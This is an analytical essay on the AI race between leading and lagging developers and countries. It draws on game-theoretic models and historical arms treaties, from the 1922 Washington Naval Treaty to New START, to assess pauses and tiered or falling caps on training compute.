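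A leader's best choice also depends on how dangerous racing is. At low risk, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. At high risk, a leader gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A leader in that position needs to know what its follower will do after catching up, which it can't learn by measuring the gap.

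### The footrace

Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent starts ten miles from it, should run. If both are at the starting line, they should agree to cancel the race, giving up a chance at the prize to avoid the risk of death.

How large a lead makes a runner refuse depends on the stakes. It also depends on a danger that the footrace leaves out, which is that AI might destroy both sides. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, includes this danger. As an illustration, let winning be worth 1, losing −1, a disaster −9 and a joint halt 0. If d is the risk of disaster and w is the leader's chance of winning, the value of racing is:

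(1 − d) × (2w − 1) − 9d

A side that secretly continued while its rival had stopped would be sure to win, so w would be 1.

| Risk of disaster | Leader's chance of winning | Value of racing to the leader | Value of cheating on a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 50% | −0.45 | 0.50 |
| 15% | 90% | −0.67 | −0.50 |
| 15% | 50% | −1.35 | −0.50 |

At a 5% risk of disaster, whether the leader will agree to a halt depends on the gap. The leader refuses if its chance of winning is above 74%, and accepts at parity. Either side would still gain by cheating, so a halt would need inspections. At a 15% risk, the leader prefers a halt however far ahead it is, and neither side wants to cheat if it is confident that the other has stopped. The footrace argument therefore matters most to leaders who think the risk of disaster is fairly low.

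Two rivals may keep racing even if each would stop if the other did. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this situation. If the firms have too little trust in each other's rationality, they race until a disaster happens. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or never. Detecting a rival's stop faster usually helps, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

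Without an agreement, secrecy can reduce the risk of disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the chance of disaster with two teams falls from 67% to 50% if neither knows its own or its rival's capability, because a leader can't react to a rival close behind. But under an agreement, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. If the agreed pace were half of full speed and cheating took six months to detect, a cheat could gain three months of full-speed progress before its rival responded.

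### When an extra month matters most

Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the AI race has no fixed finish line and that a large lead may be worth more than a small one. They consider a case where AI that is 5% better captures an extra 5% of the world economy, but AI that is 10% better captures 20%. This effect, which they call momentum, could arise if AI speeds up economic growth and the leading country reinvests its gains in better AI. An extra step ahead is then worth least when the rivals are level, so they would give up the least by stopping at that point.

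Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes the opposite assumption. In the model, AI companies compete for a prize of fixed size, and each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. An extra month raises a company's chance of winning from 50% to 51.9% if the two are level, but adds only 0.9 percentage points if it is already two years ahead, so companies gain most from racing when they are level.

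In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would extend that period to 69 months. Gan takes several inputs from the AI Futures Project, including its illustrative 75% risk at full speed, so these results are also illustrative.

Gan's assumption seems closer to competition for customers, who can compare two models and buy the better one. Momentum may better describe rivalry between governments if AI greatly accelerates research and military production. But even under Gan's assumption, a close race gives companies a reason to want a common rule. A company can raise its chance of winning only by lowering the others' chances, so together they take on more danger without making the prize larger.

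### Relative gains

A country may refuse a deal that would benefit it because its rival would benefit more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that more optimistic scholars had misunderstood how this concern holds back cooperation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI with a formula:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

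The number ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. Suppose a deal would raise a leader's capability by 4 and its rival's by 6. If ψ is 0, the leader gains 4 in security and signs. If ψ is 1, it loses 2 and refuses. When ψ is 1, one side's gain in security is always the other's loss, so no deal can benefit both.

The formula leaves out the risk of a shared disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes it, but concludes that it wouldn't slow the race. A disaster would harm both sides whoever caused it, so the risk cancels out when each side decides whether to move first. This argument is convincing only if someone will build the dangerous system anyway. If one side's restraint makes the other more likely to stop, it also makes the disaster less likely, so each side has a reason to consider the risk.

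In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal replied to the relative-gains argument. He agreed that relative gains make cooperation harder between two countries, but found that they matter much less among three or more. For example, one member of a trade deal may gain more than the other, but both can gain on the countries outside it.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Robert Powell argued that countries worry about relative gains because of the constraints they face, not because of their preferences. A country has reason to fear a rival's larger gain if the rival could later use it against the country. According to an essay on E-IR, this makes cooperation unlikely when countries would lose little by fighting, but feasible when they would lose a lot. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993),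 Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions avoided the main argument and that Powell had overlooked other reasons why countries care about relative gains.

Powell's argument implies that the United States and China should worry less about small differences in AI if neither could use them to win a war. James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even very advanced AI would not free nuclear powers from the threat of retaliation. An attacker could not rehearse a strike on all of its enemy's nuclear weapons, and the enemy could use decoys or move its weapons unpredictably.

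But governments act on what they believe. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that a country might attack because it feared an AI breakthrough, even if it was technically impossible. Fear of falling behind could also make officials accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026).

### The commitment problem

In Fearon's account of commitment problems, a power that expects to be overtaken distrusts any deal that would speed its rival's rise, because the rival may break the deal once it is stronger.

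Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. The leader has a 70% chance of winning a conflict today but will have only a 40% chance after its rival overtakes it. A conflict costs each side 10, so fighting now is worth 60 to the leader and 20 to the rival. If the rival offered the leader 65 permanently and kept 35, both would do better than by fighting. But after overtaking the leader, the rival could cut its offer to just over 30, since fighting would then be worth only 30 to the leader. The leader expects this and may fight now, although both would prefer the original deal.

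Goldstein and Salib warn that the same reasoning might lead a country to start a war in the context of AI because it expected to be weaker later. A leader that decides against a pause would usually keep racing rather than go to war. If it did pause, its rival would catch up, and the leader would have to trust the rival not to pull ahead.

A changing gap causes this problem more than a narrow one does. Two rivals that have stayed a month apart for years may trust each other's incentives more than two whose two-year gap is shrinking quickly. Since early 2025, Chinese models have mostly stayed several months behind American ones, so the trend gives the United States little reason to expect to be overtaken, though a one-sided pause would create that expectation.

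Before enforcing an agreement, countries also have to choose its terms. Fearon points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long future relationship makes cheating less attractive, because a cheat could lose years of cooperation. But it also encourages each side to hold out for better terms, because the terms will last longer. Parity may make terms easier to agree on, since equal limits are an obvious compromise, as they were for the American and Russian nuclear arsenals under New START. With a wide gap, the leader would probably want to preserve its advantage while the follower asked for equality.

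### Two leaders and many open-weight followers

Most of these theories concern a small number of similar rivals. Suppose instead that two leaders are one month apart and many open-weight developers are seven months behind. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the level of safety a leader can maintain depends on how far behind its nearest rival is. If the two leaders paused together, their nearest active rival would be seven months behind instead of one. They could at first maintain up to seven times as much safety, assuming equal enmity and that months of lead translate evenly into capability. After four months, followers advancing at the leaders' pre-pause pace would be only three months behind, and much of the benefit would be gone.

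In the model, the winner also keeps the prize to itself, but an open-weight developer that overtook the leaders would share much of its advantage by releasing its weights. The leaders would then have less reason to fear domination, unless the developer kept its next model closed.

According to the footrace argument, the two leaders could agree to stop racing each other, but each would worry about the developers behind them. How much a seven-month lead matters depends on how far away decisive capabilities are. If they are ten years away, the followers are almost level with the leaders and would have to be part of any lasting agreement. The leaders could stop briefly without much danger of losing if those capabilities are only months away.

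Gan finds that companies would slow to the pace of a common rule if they all published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead by racing. Open-weight followers don't have this effect, since the leaders keep their findings private and can still compete for a head start of several months. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, which would benefit from anything American companies published.

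Snidal's point about larger groups is less encouraging for a pause than for trade. Both members of a trade deal can gain on outsiders, but a pause makes its members lose ground to outsiders, who also benefit from any reduction in global risk without giving anything up. Concern about relative gains could therefore be a weaker obstacle between the two leaders but a stronger one to a pause that left the followers out.

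The commitment problem is also harder with many followers, because one developer's promise to stop at the frontier doesn't bind the others. But the theory usually takes the rising power's growth as given, whereas AI followers would probably slow down if the leaders they learn from stopped. The two leaders would then have more time to bring the followers into the agreement.

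## Arms treaties between leading and lagging powers

Governments faced the problem of rivals catching up before AI, with battleships and later with nuclear weapons. Their treaties offer evidence about why a leading power might accept a limit and what a lagging power did under it.

### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began racing to build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Britain had the largest fleet, but the United States had the strongest economy and 15 new capital ships under construction, so it could expect to take the lead. Japan was a distant third and planned a new fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers.

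President Warren Harding invited the other naval powers to a conference in Washington in November 1921. At the first session, his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the delegates by naming the ships each country should scrap. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921) based the plan on each navy's existing strength, including work already done on unfinished ships. The United States offered to scrap all 15 of its new ships, on which it had spent more than $330 million, and 15 older ones. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* put the total offer at 845,740 tons.

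Under the final deal the United States gave up 30 existing or planned capital ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limits the three countries' capital ships in the ratio 5:5:3. It allowed France and Italy a third of the American tonnage each. With a few exceptions, the five countries could not start new capital ships for ten years, and no later ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

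The table lists these limits in tons, along with the limit Hughes unsuccessfully proposed for smaller ships and the cruiser limits that followed in 1930.

| | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept in 1922 | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 | 60% |
| Capital-ship limit, 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft-carrier limit, 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
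| Cruisers and destroyers, proposed in 1921 but dropped | 450,000 | 450,000 | 270,000 | 60% |
| Heavy-cruiser limit, 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light-cruiser limit, 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |

### Why all three navies accepted

The United States could afford a naval arms race better than any other country, but Congress did not want to pay for one. It voted overwhelmingly for a resolution calling for a conference to reduce naval spending, and President Harding gave in. According to the historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, Harding planned to ask politely first and threaten a race if the other powers refused. The offer was credible because the American ships were already under construction.

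Britain accepted equality with the United States after more than a century as the leading naval power. In The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, John Maurer of the US Naval War College attributes this to cost. The British economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, and the prime minister, David Lloyd George, feared competing with a country that had the greatest resources in the world. Without a treaty, Britain would probably have had to spend enormous sums or fall behind.

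Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915 and took up almost a third of national spending. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, privately admitted there was no chance of completing the planned fleet (Costlow 2022, *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*). He also saw that limits would shrink the American fleet along with his own (National WWII Museum, *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*).

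Japanese planners wanted at least 70% of American naval strength, which they thought they needed to win a war in the Pacific. The Americans insisted on 60%, and their codebreakers had read Japanese cables that showed Japan would settle for it. Katō accepted 60% in exchange for a freeze on new bases and fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines, so an American fleet sent to Japanese waters would have no well-equipped bases nearby. Hughes saw little loss in the freeze because he expected Congress to refuse the money for those bases anyway. Maurer concludes that the treaty left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

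The weaker power therefore had a good reason to accept a fixed ratio. In an unrestricted race, Japan would probably have fallen below 60%.

### The shift to cruisers

Hughes had wanted the same 5:5:3 ratio for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain wanted far more cruisers than the ratio allowed to protect its empire, and France refused a tight limit on submarines. The treaty therefore did not limit how many of these ships a country could have. It only limited each ship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

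Navies soon began building cruisers up to that maximum, and these became known as treaty cruisers. France and Japan in particular used the missing limits to make up for their inferiority in capital ships, according to Pen & Sword's *Warships After London*. But the leading powers used them too. Dingman notes that after the treaty Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined. Congress was slower, authorising eight of the larger cruisers and at first funding only two.

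At a conference in Geneva in 1927, the Americans tried to extend the Washington ratio to smaller ships. The British and Americans quarrelled over the size and number of cruisers, Japan wanted a better ratio, and the delegates left without an agreement.

The Great Depression made governments keener to save money, and they tried again in London in 1930. The resulting treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the ban on new capital ships to the end of 1936 for all three countries. It removed another three American, five British and one Japanese capital ship from service, which left the countries with 15, 15 and 9, an exact 5:5:3 ratio.

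The cruiser tonnages listed in EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* were a compromise. Japan got just under 70% of American strength in smaller warships as a whole, but only about 60% in heavy cruisers, which admirals on both sides considered essential. To keep this long-term advantage, the United States, the leading power, agreed not to complete the last of its heavy cruisers until 1938. Japan would therefore have 72.2% of American heavy-cruiser strength in 1935, and its share would then decline.

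Henry Stimson, by then secretary of state, hinted that the United States and Britain would sign without Japan if it refused. Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, needed the emperor's support to overcome opposition from his own naval staff. Six weeks after he secured ratification, a gunman shot him, and he died months later. Officers who opposed the treaties then pushed those who supported them out of influential posts in the navy.

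### Japan's withdrawal

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty after the required two years. Its ambassador explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and replace the treaty with a fairer one, and it proposed a common upper limit for the largest navies. Hull (1934) expressed the American government's regret in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* and argued that the existing treaties had served all the signatories. By then, naval ratios had become a mark of national status, and neither side would give way. The Japanese delegates walked out of the next London conference in January 1936, and the main limits expired at the end of that year.

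A Japanese spokesman denied that Japan wanted to match the American and British fleets, but complained that the United States was causing unease by building up to its treaty limits, according to the newspaper report *Naval Policy*. Under President Franklin Roosevelt, Congress had approved more than a hundred new ships. The United States could add many of them without breaking the treaty because it had not used its full allowance. The ratio of legal limits can differ greatly from the ratio of actual fleets, and a follower may feel threatened when a leader starts to use what the treaty allows.

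According to Dingman, historians broadly agree that the naval treaties saved money and improved relations but did not stop navies from competing in design. The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. But the lack of Pacific bases pushed American officers to develop longer-range submarines and better aircraft carriers, which helped the United States win the war. After leaving the treaties, Japan spent heavily on the Yamato-class battleships, the largest ever built, and neglected its defences against submarines.

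The Washington Naval Treaty's capital-ship ratio held for about 14 years, far longer than most proposed AI pauses. Japan never caught up under the treaty, and it left because its leaders no longer accepted being behind.

### SALT I and the uncapped lead in warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, took place after the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in the number of land-based long-range missiles. The United States had stopped adding long-range missile launchers in 1967, with 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines. The Soviet Union kept building and overtook it on land around 1970.

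The Interim Agreement of May 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles for five years. It did not state how many launchers each country already had, but American estimates put the Soviet total at 1,618, including those under construction. A protocol allowed the United States up to 710 submarine launchers and the Soviet Union up to 950, but any above 656 for the United States and 740 for the Soviet Union had to replace older launchers. This left the United States with 1,710 launchers in total and the Soviet Union with about 2,358.

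American negotiators could accept the smaller number because the United States was ahead in other ways. It had begun to deploy missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The Soviet Union had not yet tested one. The agreement did not limit MIRVs or bombers, and the United States led in bombers too. The freeze also did little to constrain the United States, since it had no plans to build more launchers during those five years, while the Soviet Union was adding them quickly.

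By the late 1970s, the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and typically ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. Together with its remaining single-warhead missiles, and counting older submarine missiles as one target each, it could aim at roughly:

550 × 3 + 496 × 10 + 664 = 7,274 targets

It had quadrupled the number of targets that its missiles could strike without adding a launcher.

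The American advantage in MIRVs was temporary. The Soviet Union tested MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them in the mid-1970s. Its land-based missiles could carry more weight, so it eventually had more land-based warheads than the United States. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs. A ban before either side had deployed them might have preserved more of the American advantage than open competition did, though it would have been hard to verify.

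For many in Congress, the unequal launcher numbers outweighed the lead in warheads. Senator Henry Jackson amended the law approving the agreement to ask the president to seek a later treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, met that demand at Vladivostok in November 1974 by agreeing that each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which up to 1,320 could carry multiple warheads.

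The SALT II treaty of June 1979 kept equal ceilings on launchers and bombers and would have lowered each side's total to 2,250 by the end of 1981. According to data the two countries exchanged, the Soviet Union had 2,504 and the United States 2,283, so the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 and the United States only 33. But the treaty also let the Soviet Union keep 308 launchers for very heavy missiles, a class the United States didn't have, so critics still considered it unequal. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. Both governments said they would not undercut it, but the United States deliberately exceeded one of its limits in 1986.

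Jackson's amendment shows a risk in any agreement that balances different kinds of advantages. The negotiators had accepted an easily counted Soviet lead in exchange for an American lead that was harder to count, and domestic critics focused on the Soviet lead.

### Nuclear testing: a pause and a partial ban

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The United States had carried out almost 200 tests and the Soviet Union fewer than 90. They had signed no treaty, so each country could end the pause when it liked.

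American scientists and officials disagreed about how a halt to nuclear testing would affect their country's lead. The physicist Edward Teller, a prominent opponent of a halt, argued that the Soviet Union could test in secret while American laboratories lost their momentum. Supporters replied that the country that had run more tests had less to gain from further ones, so a verified ban would preserve its advantage.

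The pause in nuclear testing lasted almost three years. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and it exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the most powerful bomb ever tested. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but didn't return to a full series in the atmosphere until April 1962. Preparing so many Soviet tests must have taken months, so the work must have begun during the pause. An AI developer could similarly use a pause to prepare for its next training runs.

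The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Senate that this would prolong American superiority, because underground tests were more difficult and expensive and the United States had more experience with them. The physicist Edward Teller opposed the treaty, partly because it would stop the United States from studying how nuclear explosions affected missile defences. The military chiefs supported it on condition that underground testing continued vigorously. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

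Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. The Soviet Union gained the experience that McNamara had counted on it lacking. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the two countries agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They didn't ratify it until 1990, after negotiating better ways to measure explosions, but both had promised to observe the limit from 1976. By then, each had many useful designs below the limit.

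It is unclear from this record whether the limits preserved or wasted the American lead. The Soviet Union continued to advance under both treaties, but it might have advanced faster with unrestricted tests. McNamara's argument was at least partly right, because the treaty made each test harder for the country with less experience, though it held that country back much less than a complete ban would have.

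### Growth by countries outside a treaty

A treaty between two leading powers does not stop a third country from building up its forces. The naval powers faced this problem in the 1930s, when Germany began to rebuild its fleet. In 1935 Britain signed a separate agreement that allowed Germany a fleet of up to 35% of Britain's tonnage. France, which bordered Germany and had not been consulted, started building new battleships that exceeded its own allowance under the Washington treaty.

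In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union, which was ahead in this class, destroyed 1,846 missiles, and the United States destroyed 846. China was not a party and built a large force of such missiles over the following decades. In 2017 the head of American forces in the Pacific told Congress that more than 90% of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had signed it.

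The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019. Its legal reason was that Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. But President Trump also complained that China was free to build missiles that the treaty barred the United States from building. The day after the withdrawal, the defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to place new missiles in Asia. We can't tell whether China alone would have led the United States to leave, since the Russian violation gave it a sufficient reason. But China's missiles made staying in the treaty a greater military disadvantage for the United States and reduced its incentive to repair the treaty.

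New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads in mid-2024, roughly three times as many as in 2020, and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. Maurer notes that in 2021, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists counted about 300 apparent missile silos under construction in China.

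China would therefore still have been well below New START's limit in 2030. Americans disagree about whether that matters. Some argue that the United States needs enough weapons to deter both Russia and China at once, so a limit designed for Russia alone is too low. A bipartisan commission appointed by Congress took roughly this view in 2023 and recommended preparing to deploy more warheads. Others reply that the existing force could survive an attack and retaliate against both countries, and that without a limit Russia can expand too. Trump has wanted China in any new agreement, but China refuses to join while the American and Russian arsenals are so much larger.

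The same disagreement could arise over AI. If the leaders judge their security by the combined strength of everyone outside the agreement, even a follower far below the limit can make them want to raise it.

### Four outcomes

The cases fall into four groups according to what happened to the balance between the powers. Some treaties appear in more than one group because their outcomes differed from weapon to weapon.

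| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ratio frozen | Capital ships from 1922 to 1936 |
| Ratio shifted | Smaller warships in 1930, where Japan got almost 70%; missile launchers, from unequal totals in 1972 to equal ceilings in 1974 and 1979 |
| Competition moved to what was not limited | Cruisers and submarines after 1922; underground tests after 1963; multiple warheads after 1972 |
| Treaty undone by an outsider | The INF Treaty, in part; so far, the replacement of New START |

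The Washington treaty and the testing pause both ended because a member chose to leave, not because an outsider undermined them. The treaties slowed followers in the areas they limited, but whenever those areas were only part of what made a country strong, leaders and determined followers put their money into other areas.

The leaders' motives are less encouraging for an AI pause. In 1921 Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships that the United States gave up. In 1963 the United States kept the kind of testing in which it was ahead, and in 1972 it had no plans for more launchers. None of these treaties required a leader to give up what it was most determined to build. Leading AI developers, by contrast, have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power. Fear of an AI disaster could still persuade them to stop, but these treaties offer little evidence of a leader giving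 up that much for safety.

### How far a limit on training resembles a limit on ships

Limits on ships and launchers worked partly because each ship or launcher kept roughly the same value for years. Hughes's naval experts believed tonnage was a fair measure of a fleet's relative strength. A new 35,000-ton battleship was better than an old one, but the improvement was limited. Training compute is a much less stable unit, because better algorithms keep letting developers build more capable models under a fixed cap.

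MIRVs are the closest historical parallel to gains in AI efficiency, because they also multiplied what each counted unit could do. The United States took most of the 1970s to raise the number of targets per launcher about fourfold. At an efficiency gain of 6× a year, AI developers would get the same increase from each unit of compute in about ten months. If that rate continued for five years, the length of SALT I, the gain would be almost 8,000-fold.

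The naval treaty also restricted improvements to existing ships. A country could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to a capital ship, but in most cases it could not give the ship larger guns or thicker side armour. The treaty did not provide for inspections, so countries relied on notices from one another and their own observations. A similar rule for AI would have to cover further training of existing models, new methods, and the use of more computing power when models are run. It would be harder to monitor because improving a model does not visibly change a data centre. The naval treaty called for a conference on technical developments after eight years, but an AI agreement would need to revisit its limits every few months.

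A ratio would also buy a leader less time than the naval figures suggest. In recent years effective compute at the frontier has grown by about 30× a year, so a leader allowed five units of training compute for every three of a follower's would have an advantage worth:

12 × ln(5 / 3) / ln(30) = 1.8 months

Japan found a fleet 60% the size of America's humiliating and militarily dangerous. But a Chinese developer with 60% of an American company's training compute, and equally good methods, would be only about 2.4 months behind, at the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months for each doubling of compute.

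Secret preparation is also quicker in AI than it was with battleships. A battleship took about three years to build, and other countries could see it in the shipyard, so they had time to respond to a violation. A large training run may take around three months. The Washington treaty's two-year notice period covered much of the time needed to build a new fleet, but in AI, two years would be several times longer than the present American lead. With only the six months' notice that SALT I required, a country training in secret could come close to erasing that lead before the agreement formally ended.

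Under the Washington treaty, no signatory could give or sell a warship to another navy, or build one above the treaty's size limits for a country outside the treaty. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on releasing or transferring the weights of powerful models. But unlike a country that gave away a battleship, a developer can release a model's weights to everyone and keep using them. Once people have copied the weights, nobody can scrap them the way the navies scrapped their ships.

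Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft, because countries could easily adapt civilian aircraft for military use. AI chips pose the same difficulty, since companies use the same kinds of chip to train models and to serve customers. But chips, like missile launchers, are easier to track than algorithms, because only a few companies make the most advanced ones and large data centres are hard to hide. The parties to an agreement could count the chips in each country more reliably than the operations in each training run, though they would still need some way to check what the chips were being used for.

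The naval case also suggests why a follower might accept a fixed share of computing power. Katō accepted 60% because he expected to do worse in an open race. If Chinese leaders believed that chip restrictions would shrink their share of the world's computing power, they might find a fixed ratio attractive too. If they expected better algorithms or domestic chips to close the gap, they would have more reason to hold out for equality, as Japan eventually did.

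## Caps set in stages or by tier to keep followers from drawing level

The Washington Naval Treaty gave each navy its own limit. Most proposals to cap AI training would set the same limit for everyone, which would stop the leaders but let the developers below them catch up. Other designs change the limit over time, hold followers to a lower one, or restrict something other than compute.

### Why a fixed cap brings followers level

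Suppose a leader's best model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and a follower's took 10²⁶, using equally good methods. Every year, each developer's training compute grows fivefold and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so its effective compute grows 15-fold. At that pace, the follower is about seven months behind.

Governments then cap every training run at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The leader can't use more compute, but better algorithms still triple its effective compute each year, so it is nine times as large after two years. The follower gets the same gains from algorithms and can also increase its compute fivefold, reaching the cap after a year. The leader then no longer has a lead, because both train equally large models with equally good methods.

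Many other developers could do the same. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and over 200 by 2030. Some companies would account for several of those models, but a leader held to a cap near that level would still have far more equals than it has now.

The table compares the same leader and follower under different rules. It gives the effective compute of each developer's best model after two years, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. It leaves out spillover and assumes both developers keep buying chips at the old rate.

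| Rule | Leader | Follower | When the follower draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1,125 | 225 | Never |
| Fixed cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 45 | 45 | After 12 months |
| The same cap, cut threefold a year | 5 | 5 | After 7 months |
| Fixed limit on capability | 5 | 5 | After 7 months |
| Limit on capability, raised tenfold after a year | 50 | 50 | After 7 months, and again after 17 |
| Tiered caps of 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁶ FLOP | 45 | 9 | Never |
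| Fixed cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a ban on algorithm research | 5 | 5 | After 12 months |
| Cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and a ban on algorithm research | 5 | 1 | Never |

Both AI leaders and people who want a pause for safety reasons criticize a fixed cap. Leaders lose most of the benefit of owning more chips, although they can still use them for experiments and for serving customers. Those who want a pause object that capability keeps rising even though the cap stops compute from growing.

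### Lowering the cap on a schedule

To hold capability still, a cap has to fall as fast as algorithms improve. If g is the yearly gain in efficiency, the rule is:

cap after t years = starting cap / g^t

If algorithms improved threefold a year, a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 5.6 × 10²⁵ after two years and 2 × 10²⁴ after five to offset the gains. With sixfold gains, it would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 6 × 10²². If regulators underestimated g and cut the cap threefold a year while algorithms improved sixfold, the effective compute of the best permitted model would double every year.

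A falling cap stops the frontier, but it also lets the follower draw level after seven months instead of 12, because the leader no longer improves while the follower is catching up. A leader that cared only about its lead would therefore prefer the fixed cap. The follower could object too, because it would have bought chips that it soon couldn't use for large training runs.

A cap far below existing models has the opposite effect on the gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from MIRI. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have exceeded the cap.

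The draft would let people keep using today's AI. In the example, the leader would keep its model and the follower its weaker one, but neither could train a replacement of the same size. Even if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, it would be more than four years before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match the follower's existing model, and more than five and a half before one could match the leader's. Distillation could shorten both periods. The limit would also have to cover further training of existing models, or developers would improve the ones they had.

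Scher and colleagues nevertheless list the loss of the American technological lead as a drawback of their plan. The United States would keep its better models for a while but could no longer use its larger supply of chips to pull further ahead. The draft also gives China equal standing, because the two countries would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement and could change its thresholds.

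The coalition would have to grow well beyond the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. They propose attracting other countries with security and access to AI infrastructure, and using sanctions where that fails. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist today.

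### Raising a ceiling in steps

A ceiling can also rise as developers show that their models are safe. The most detailed proposal of this kind is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a strategy the project calls Plan A.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They track down an estimated 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, which the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training models there under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at roughly the level of the most talented humans, to give researchers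 and AI systems time to work out how to align anything more powerful.

The size of the steps affects who benefits. Suppose the limit stays at the leader's present level for a year and then rises tenfold. The follower catches up after seven months and has to wait for the rest of the year. When the limit rises, the leader, which has kept buying chips, can reach the new level in one training run. The follower can get only partway at first and needs another five months to catch up. Large, infrequent steps therefore return the advantage to whoever has more chips, at least for a time, while small steps that both developers can take immediately do not.

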